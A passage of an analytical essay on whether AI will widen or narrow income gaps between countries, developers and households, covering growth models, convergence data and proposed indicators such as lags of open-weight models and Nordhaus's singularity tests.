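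Part of the convergence came from rich countries slowing down, which narrows the gap without raising incomes in poor countries. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) compares each country's income with the level that its investment, population and education would predict. Countries above their predicted level tended to grow more slowly afterwards. By this method, such slowdowns account for about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019.

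More recent data are less encouraging. Paul and Sumner find that the Gini coefficient for average income across countries, counting each country once, fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has hardly moved since. Weighting countries by population gives a steeper fall, from 0.68 to 0.44, but most of that came from China and India. Without those two, the weighted coefficient rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

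The World Bank expects developing economies other than China and India to lose nearly a decade of convergence with richer countries (*Global Economic Prospects*, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that almost half of developing economies have not narrowed the gap since 2019, and that a third of low-income economies will end 2026 poorer than before the pandemic (*World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’ for the global economy*, 2026). The World Bank blames the pandemic, wars, inflation and higher interest rates. By Paul and Sumner's measure, convergence stalled around 2015, well before companies used modern language models, so the stall is not evidence that AI has ended catch-up growth.

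The absolute gap is much harder to narrow. Average income in developing economies is about 12 percent of the level in advanced ones, according to BusinessDay. If income per person grows by 1 percent in advanced economies, it has to grow by more than 8 percent in developing ones to keep the dollar gap from widening. Hickel and Sullivan emphasize this gap in a study described in AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*. They find that rich countries have captured 4 to 10 times as much income growth as poor ones since 1960, depending on the method of converting currencies.

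### When cheap labour no longer attracts capital

Suppose a garment worker costs $30,000 a year in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one. Moving the factory saves $27,000 per job. If a machine can do the work for $10,000 a year, moving saves only $7,000. If the machine costs $1,000, the factory's owner will use it in either country and no longer has a reason to move for lower wages. Workers in the poor country could keep the jobs only by accepting less than $1,000.

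Trammell and Patel conclude that under full automation, countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to their starting capital. This is the φ = 1 case, so a poorer country could still catch up by saving more. At a return of 20 percent, a country with a fifteenth of another's capital per person would take about 54 years to catch up if it reinvested half its income and the richer country reinvested a quarter. Reinvesting half would be hard for a population that needs most of its income for food and housing.

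Automation could hurt poorer countries long before it is complete. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models a developing country that has only labour and sells labour-intensive goods to the rest of the world. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α, which pushes wages up by increasing output and down by reducing workers' share of it.

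Which effect is larger depends on how much capital the world has per worker. Suppose α rises from 0.35 to 0.45. With 3 units of capital per worker, world output rises by 12 percent but the wage falls by 6 percent. The developing country earns only wages, so its income also falls by 6 percent. With 10 units, the wage rises by about 7 percent.

Capital owners would respond to higher returns by adding capital, which raises wages again. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and owners keep investing until the return falls to its old level, workers end up better off. Workers can lose permanently if land or another resource is also scarce, because the owners of that resource may take the gains.

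A government could tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries. They also fear that a few "superstar countries" could collect most of the profits from AI, and that private companies would keep secret the kind of research that governments used to fund and publish.

### The IMF's two economies

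In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) calculate how much the gap could grow. Their model has an advanced economy with 15 times the income per person of a developing one, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. In the basic version, the two differ only in total factor productivity, the amount they produce from the same inputs. Both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which here include AI software.

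Higher wages give firms more reason to use robots. In the model,

robots per worker (advanced) / robots per worker (developing) = (wage ratio)^σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. If wages differ tenfold, the advanced economy has 10 times as many robots per worker at σ = 1 and 1,000 times as many at σ = 3. An improvement in robots then matters far more to the advanced economy.

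Alonso and colleagues double the productivity of robots in both economies. Solving their equations gives these long-run results:

| σ | Output in the advanced economy | Output in the developing economy | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% | 15.0 |
| 2 | +15% | +0.9% | 17.0 |
| 3 | +39% | +0.15% | 20.8 |

The developing economy gains almost nothing at σ = 3 because robots initially account for only about 0.02 percent of its income, compared with 4 percent in the advanced economy.

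After one doubling, the ratio settles at its new level, so the lead doesn't keep growing. Further doublings could change that. At σ = 3, if each economy pays for its own investment, the advanced economy needs just over two doublings, and the developing one almost six, before it can keep growing by adding robots and other capital without more workers. If each doubling took five years, the advanced economy would reach that point about 19 years earlier.

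Robots also affect the developing economy through investment and trade. Higher returns in the advanced economy draw investment away from the developing one, whose output falls temporarily when σ = 3. In a version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers and two kinds of goods, robots replace only the unskilled workers. The developing economy specializes in goods that need unskilled work, and the price of those goods falls. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the developing economy's output falls permanently.

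This depends on how easily robots can replace workers, which σ measures. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1 percent higher wages had about 1.65 percent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker, which is consistent with a σ above 1, but rich countries may use more robots for other reasons. Low wages have not prevented countries from adopting robots. Middle-income countries' share of the world's robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, mostly because of China. When Alonso and colleagues let robots replace only unskilled workers, without the second kind of good, the advanced economy's gain at σ = 3 falls from 39 to 23 percent and the gap widens less.

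*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a later IMF study, finds that advanced economies would probably still gain more growth than low-income countries, even if low-income countries were better prepared for AI and had better access to it.

### Cheap expertise

Alonso and colleagues hold the productivity difference between the two economies fixed, but AI might reduce it. A rural clinic without a radiologist could use AI to read its scans, and a small manufacturer could ask it how to repair an imported machine. In their model at σ = 3, a 24 percent rise in the developing economy's productivity would bring the income ratio back from 20.8 to 15.

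Help with productivity would be especially valuable because poor countries have made the least progress there. Verma (2024) finds that between 1980 and 2019, countries outside sub-Saharan Africa converged only because they accumulated equipment and education, while differences in productivity grew. Productivity began to converge after 2000, but accounted for less than half of total convergence.

Open-weight models could help the new expertise spread quickly. They trail closed models by only about four months on general tests, and a hospital or ministry can run one without depending on the company that made it. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe technologies that make workers more useful without replacing them, as microscopes and thermometers did. An AI system that helps nurses diagnose patients could raise the value of their work in countries with few doctors.

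Access to AI may not be enough for poorer countries to catch up. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) estimate that countries above a certain level of education and skills take about 25 years on average to leave the group with the lowest productivity, while those below that level take about 65. These are associations in past data, and other advantages of better-educated countries could explain part of the difference. Imam and Temple think AI could help poorer countries catch up if it makes it easier to learn and adopt new methods, but could widen the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

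AI use rose in every developing region in the second half of 2025, according to Lichtenberg's summary of the World Bank report. But developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-center capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than 0.1 percent. People there can use data centers abroad if they have internet connections and can pay foreign suppliers. Leading models also have little training data in the languages of about half the world's population. Axios reports that the World Bank's economists say many developing economies also lack technical expertise. The increase in AI use doesn't show that workers in these regions are becoming more productive.

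### Land, energy and minerals

Countries with few skilled workers may have other things that an automated economy needs. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centers in Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, if machines can fully replace workers and only natural resources are scarce, the owners of those resources eventually receive all the gains from higher productivity.

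Catching up through natural resources could take poorer countries a long time. Natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of world income, and Trammell and Patel see little sign of that share rising soon. Even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, they would get only that 5 percent, and they own much less. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

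AI could also reduce demand for some resources. If it makes transport and industry use less oil, countries that rely on selling oil could become poorer even as the world becomes richer. Exporters of rare earth metals might still do well, so a rise in average resource prices would not help every exporter.

### Output at home, profits abroad

Gross domestic product measures what is produced in a country, whoever owns the factories, while gross national income measures what the country's residents earn, including from property abroad. Automation could create a large gap between the two, because a factory that needs no workers can operate in a poor country while its profits go to owners abroad.

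Suppose a country produces and earns $5 billion a year. Foreign investors build automated factories that add $2 billion of output, of which local staff receive $100 million and the owners $1.9 billion. Domestic product rises by 40 percent, but national income by only 2 percent. A 20 percent tax on the profits would bring in $380 million and raise the gain in national income to almost 10 percent, but the owners might then build their next factory in a country with lower taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want international rules that let countries tax digital business within their borders, along with a minimum tax rate on capital.

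Residents of a poor country can also own capital abroad. In Alonso and colleagues' model, the developing economy lends to the advanced one while returns on robots are high there. In the long run, the interest lets the developing economy consume more than it produces. If its government blocked capital outflows, the country would avoid most of the temporary fall in output but lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

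In the model, each economy has a single household that earns both the wages and the interest. In a real country, most of the interest would go to the few people who could afford to invest abroad. National income could therefore catch up with that of richer countries while the wages most people live on did not.

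## Measurements that would tell the two regimes apart

A useful signal has to differ between the divergent and stabilizing regimes while the gap between the leader and its rival is still small. If it appears only once the leader is a hundred times as large, it comes too late to be much use.

The trend in the gap, rather than its size, distinguishes the two regimes. If Harrow has ten times Pell's chips but the ratio falls by 5 percent a year, the regime is stabilizing. A ratio of 1.1 would be more worrying if it kept rising.

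Fast growth in total AI output doesn't tell the two regimes apart. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,500 percent in both 2024 and 2025. If every developer's output had grown 26-fold each year, the ratio between any two developers' outputs would have stayed the same.

High profits can come from a temporary shortage or from a leader that has stopped reinvesting. A leader that puts all its money into compute may report a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

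### Does growth rise with size?

The most direct test compares each actor's size at one date with its growth afterwards. In the compute equation, the percentage growth rate g is sK^(φ−1). For two actors with the same s,

φ = 1 + ln(g₁/g₂) / ln(K₁/K₂).

Harrow grew by 50 percent from 100,000 chips and Pell by 80 percent from 50,000, which gives the earlier φ of 0.32. With many actors, φ is one plus the slope from a regression of the log of growth rate on the log of size. A positive slope suggests divergence, and a negative slope suggests stabilization.

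An error in one starting figure can reverse the result. Suppose an outsider correctly counts Harrow's 150,000 chips in the second year but estimates 120,000 for the first. Harrow's growth then looks like 25 percent, and φ comes out at −0.33. If the first estimate is 80,000, φ comes out at 1.19. With many actors, random errors in starting size tend to make the actors appear to converge, because an actor whose starting size is overestimated also seems to grow too slowly. A similar bias arises if small firms that go bankrupt disappear from the data, because the remaining small firms seem to grow unusually fast.

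Other differences can make a lead look self-reinforcing when it isn't. Large developers may attract more outside money because they are older or have better-known founders. The best comparison is between actors that differ in size by chance, like the scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant.

Following one company over time still doesn't separate the effect of compute on revenue from that of growing demand. OpenAI's compute grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 and its revenue about tenfold, which suggests that revenue rises by 1.02 percent for each 1 percent increase in compute. But if growing demand would have doubled revenue without any new compute, compute accounts for only a fivefold rise, and the estimate drops to 0.71 percent.

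### Leads that outlast their cause

Another test starts when the original advantage ends. Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between two actors. If G changes from G₀ to G₁ over t years, its yearly growth rate is

λ = ln(G₁/G₀)/t.

Suppose the chip shortage that helped Harrow ends with Harrow holding twice as many chips as Pell. If the ratio two years later is 2.2, λ is about 6 percent a year and the lead is compounding. If the ratio is 1.7, λ is about −13 percent a year and the log gap halves about every five years.

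It is hard to know whether the cause of a lead has ended. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. But American export controls on chips are still in force, so we can't conclude from this lead that it would continue without them.

How often followers overtake leaders is easier to observe. If G is 0.1 and its random yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the follower has a 31 percent chance of being ahead a year later. If G is 0.4, the chance is only 2 percent. Overtaking should therefore become rarer in a divergent regime but continue in a stabilizing regime with similar competitors.

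Frequent overtaking in a young market rules out very little, because the outcome may still depend on luck. A lack of overtaking does not prove divergence either, since a lead can be large and stable. The answer also depends on who counts as a competitor. In 2025, the leading seller on OpenRouter changed several times, but the country with the best model stayed the same.

### Returns on large and small fortunes

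For households, the test is whether larger fortunes earn higher returns at the same level of risk. These differences in returns persist or grow with wealth in a divergent regime, while in a stabilizing regime they fade, or taxes and inheritance offset them.

Researchers have to rank people by their wealth before the return. Suppose two people each start with $100,000, and by luck alone one gains 20 percent while the other loses 20 percent. If researchers rank them by final wealth, the richer person has a return 40 percentage points higher, even though they started with the same amount. The Norwegian and Swedish studies also show how debt and risk can exaggerate the advantage of being rich.

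Even if richer owners do earn higher returns, the cause may be skill rather than wealth. Inheritances can help separate the two. If people's returns rise after they inherit, at the same level of risk, the size of their fortune probably matters. If their returns stay the same, richer owners may simply be better investors. Lasting differences in skill would still make fortunes diverge, but giving everyone access to the same investments would do less to prevent that.

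The equivalent comparison for developers is revenue per chip between larger and smaller developers in the same market and year. If larger developers earn more per chip, private returns rise with size.

### The same lag at a faster pace

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. If effective compute starts doubling every three months instead of every six, a four-month lag has to fall to two months to keep the gap from growing. In a stabilizing regime, lags therefore shorten at least as fast as progress speeds up.

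Epoch AI measured an average gap between open-weight and closed models of about 7 index points in October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. This increase is smaller than the uncertainty in such comparisons.

A lag can also fail to show a sudden jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. The lag counts the time since the leader passed the follower's current level. If the leader gained another 10 points tomorrow, that date wouldn't change, so the lag would stay the same at first. Anyone using lags to detect divergence should therefore track the gap in capability as well.

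### How long a growing gap stays hidden

Suppose the log gap between two actors is 0.2, so the leader is 22 percent larger, and the gap grows at a continuous rate of 13 percent a year. The gap would be 0.228 after one year and about 0.30 after three. Among developers whose compute triples every year, a φ of only about 1.12 would produce this growth.

If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.14. The first year's change of 0.028 is far too small to detect, and even the three-year change is smaller than the error. The change exceeds twice the error only after almost seven years, when the gap is 0.48 and the leader is 62 percent larger. Measuring every year and fitting a trend shortens the wait to about six years.

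A faster loop is detectable sooner but leaves less time to respond. If the gap grows by 70 percent a year, as in Sytsma's flywheel example, two measurements are enough to detect the change after about 15 months. The gap is again 0.48 by then, because detection depends on how much the gap has changed. After detection, the leader takes less than two years to reach five times the follower's size, compared with about nine years in the slow case.

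Real measurements can be much less precise. If the two errors are independent, Epoch AI's ranges for the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic imply an error of about 0.28 in the log gap between them, which is only 0.38. By the same standard, if the errors are also independent from one estimate to the next, OpenAI's compute would have to grow from about 1.5 times Anthropic's to 3.2 times before two estimates could confirm that the gap was growing. Errors that repeat each year, such as a wrong assumption about how many chips a cloud company rents out, partly cancel when researchers compare two dates, so keeping the same method can matter more than improving it.

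### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, this can happen if information capital, such as computers and software, easily replaces other inputs. That capital then accounts for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

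Nordhaus applied six tests to American data and published the final version of the paper in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of them and explains why it drops the others:

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
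| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now, no regular data |

Even the two positive results put a singularity far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If the share keeps rising at its trend since 2000, 0.47 percentage points a year, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Capital's share of business output was about 47 percent in the second quarter of 2026, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure. It would reach 80 percent in the 2090s at the old trend, or around 2060 at the past year's pace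 of almost one point a year. Both projections assume a constant pace, so neither is a good forecast of a process that is supposed to accelerate.

Even the direction of the signal is uncertain in the fourth test. Nordhaus expected information capital to grow faster than output as the capital improved. Stanford's researchers think this may happen early on, but that the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall because each unit of capital would produce more.

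For each of the 12 indicators in Stanford's tracker, the researchers simulate what would have happened if its trend had stopped in 2010, and compare the simulations with the latest data. A value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between 80 and 95 percent as mild. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

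Capital's share is rated "strong" because it has continued an upward trend that began long before modern AI, so a "strong" rating doesn't mean that AI has changed anything. Chance alone should also put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong group. Six are in it, but several of those measure overlapping kinds of information capital. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of real interest rates from neutral in the June version to mild in July, but kept the same explanatory note.

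Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued early in 2026 that a productivity revival was under way, and Fortune (2026) reports that he had found a small group of "power users" completing weeks of work in hours. That July, his lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth. Both can be right if few firms work this way, because large gains at a small group of firms barely change the national average.

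The statistics may also understate growth. Epoch AI estimates in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* that they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, which lowers measured economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding this would raise the latest productivity growth figure from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent, which is still far from explosive. But the missing amount could reach 2 percentage points by 2028, enough to hide a real acceleration.

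Productivity is a late signal. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), a major technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms adopt it and invest in it, and only then do national productivity and the labour market change. All these tests also concern aggregate returns, so they can't show whether any one actor is pulling ahead of the others.

### Is capital reproducing itself?

Phil Trammell, who works on the Stanford tracker, also discussed in an interview with Forethought how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can make more machines without human work. The tracker's measure for this follows each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain and adds up how much ends up paying for capital. It is called the network-adjusted private capital share. For product i, it can be written as

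nᵢ = kᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼnⱼ,

where kᵢ is the share of the price that pays for the producer's own capital, aᵢⱼ is the share spent on supplies of product j, and nⱼ is the same measure for those supplies.

Suppose a robot maker spends 20 cents of each dollar on workers, 30 on capital and 50 on parts. If the parts maker spends 40 percent of its income on workers and 60 percent on capital, the measure for robots is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60 percent. If the robot maker then replaces all its workers with machines, the measure rises to 80 percent. It can't reach 100 percent while the parts still need human work.

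The loop is complete at 100 percent, which one industry could reach long before the change was visible in national statistics. A self-replicating sector that produced 0.1 percent of national output would barely change capital's share of income, but if it doubled every year, it would be about as large as today's whole economy after ten years. Stanford's researchers therefore track the measure for electronics and for whichever industry scores highest. In July 2026, the measure for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest score in any industry was below its peak earlier this century.

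The measure can mislead if it counts monopoly profits as payments to capital. A chip company that doubled its profit margin would then seem more automated without replacing any workers. The measure also can't show how fast the loop would run, only how close it is to completion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that speed from American data on what each industry buys from the others. With full automation and no other new technology, an economy that concentrated on making more machines could double in size in about a year. This estimate assumes the automation that Stanford's measure has not yet detected.

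### Measuring the strength of feedback

Sytsma advises governments to watch for a change of regime as well as for new AI capabilities. He suggests tracking how quickly AI use expands, how much is reinvested in hardware, and how much developers learn from wider use. These correspond roughly to ρ, μ and β in his model of two economies.

A researcher could estimate μ by measuring how much faster the leader's hardware lead grows when its income lead is larger. Suppose the log income gap rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and, after allowing for the follower's own building, the hardware gap grows by an extra 0.03 a year. Dividing 0.03 by the 0.5 rise gives a μ of 0.06. In Sytsma's stable-gap example with a hardware shortage, the lead starts to grow once μ passes about 0.064, so a 10 percent error in the estimate could change which regime the researcher diagnoses.

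Total spending is much easier to measure than μ. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American output. But this spending could come from investors' expectations rather than income that AI has earned, in which case it provides little evidence about the income loop.

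How fast a lead grows is another clue. In Sytsma's simulations, leads with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to grow to a hundredfold, while those driven by investment in hardware usually took longer. He warns that followers who wait for definitive evidence may lose their chance to respond. The detection example supports this warning when loops are strong, but followers who act on one year's data would often be reacting to noise.

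### Indicators in late 2026

The latest measurements conflict. Anthropic has narrowed OpenAI's lead in compute, but the leading developers together use a growing share of the world's compute. China is much closer to the United States in models than in chip production. Open-weight models trail by about four months on general tests, but Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. American workers' share of income is at a record low, yet the self-replication measure has not risen.

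| Quantity | Divergent reading | Stabilizing reading | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute relative to Anthropic's | Rises | Falls or settles | About 1.5 at the end of 2025, probably falling |
| Five leading developers' share of world AI compute | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls | 38–51% at the end of 2025 |
| Changes of leader among AI sellers | Become rarer | Continue | Several on OpenRouter in 2025 |
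| Lag of open-weight models | Holds or grows as progress speeds up | Shrinks as progress speeds up | 4 months in general, 6–7 in cyber skills |
| Score gap of open-weight models | Grows | Shrinks or settles | 8 points in early 2026, up from about 7 |
| Nvidia's compute production relative to Huawei's | Rises | Falls or settles | About 25 times in 2026 |
| Research productivity gain per index point | Above about 15%, if r = 1 | Below about 15%, if r = 1 | Roughly 9% |
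| Returns on wealth at equal risk | Rise with wealth | Similar at all levels | Higher for the rich in Norway, mostly due to risk in Sweden |
| American workers' share of gross domestic income | Keeps falling | Levels off | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Income gaps between countries | Widen | Narrow | Little change since about 2015, counting countries equally |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Rises towards 100% | Stays well below 100% | Flat in July 2026 |
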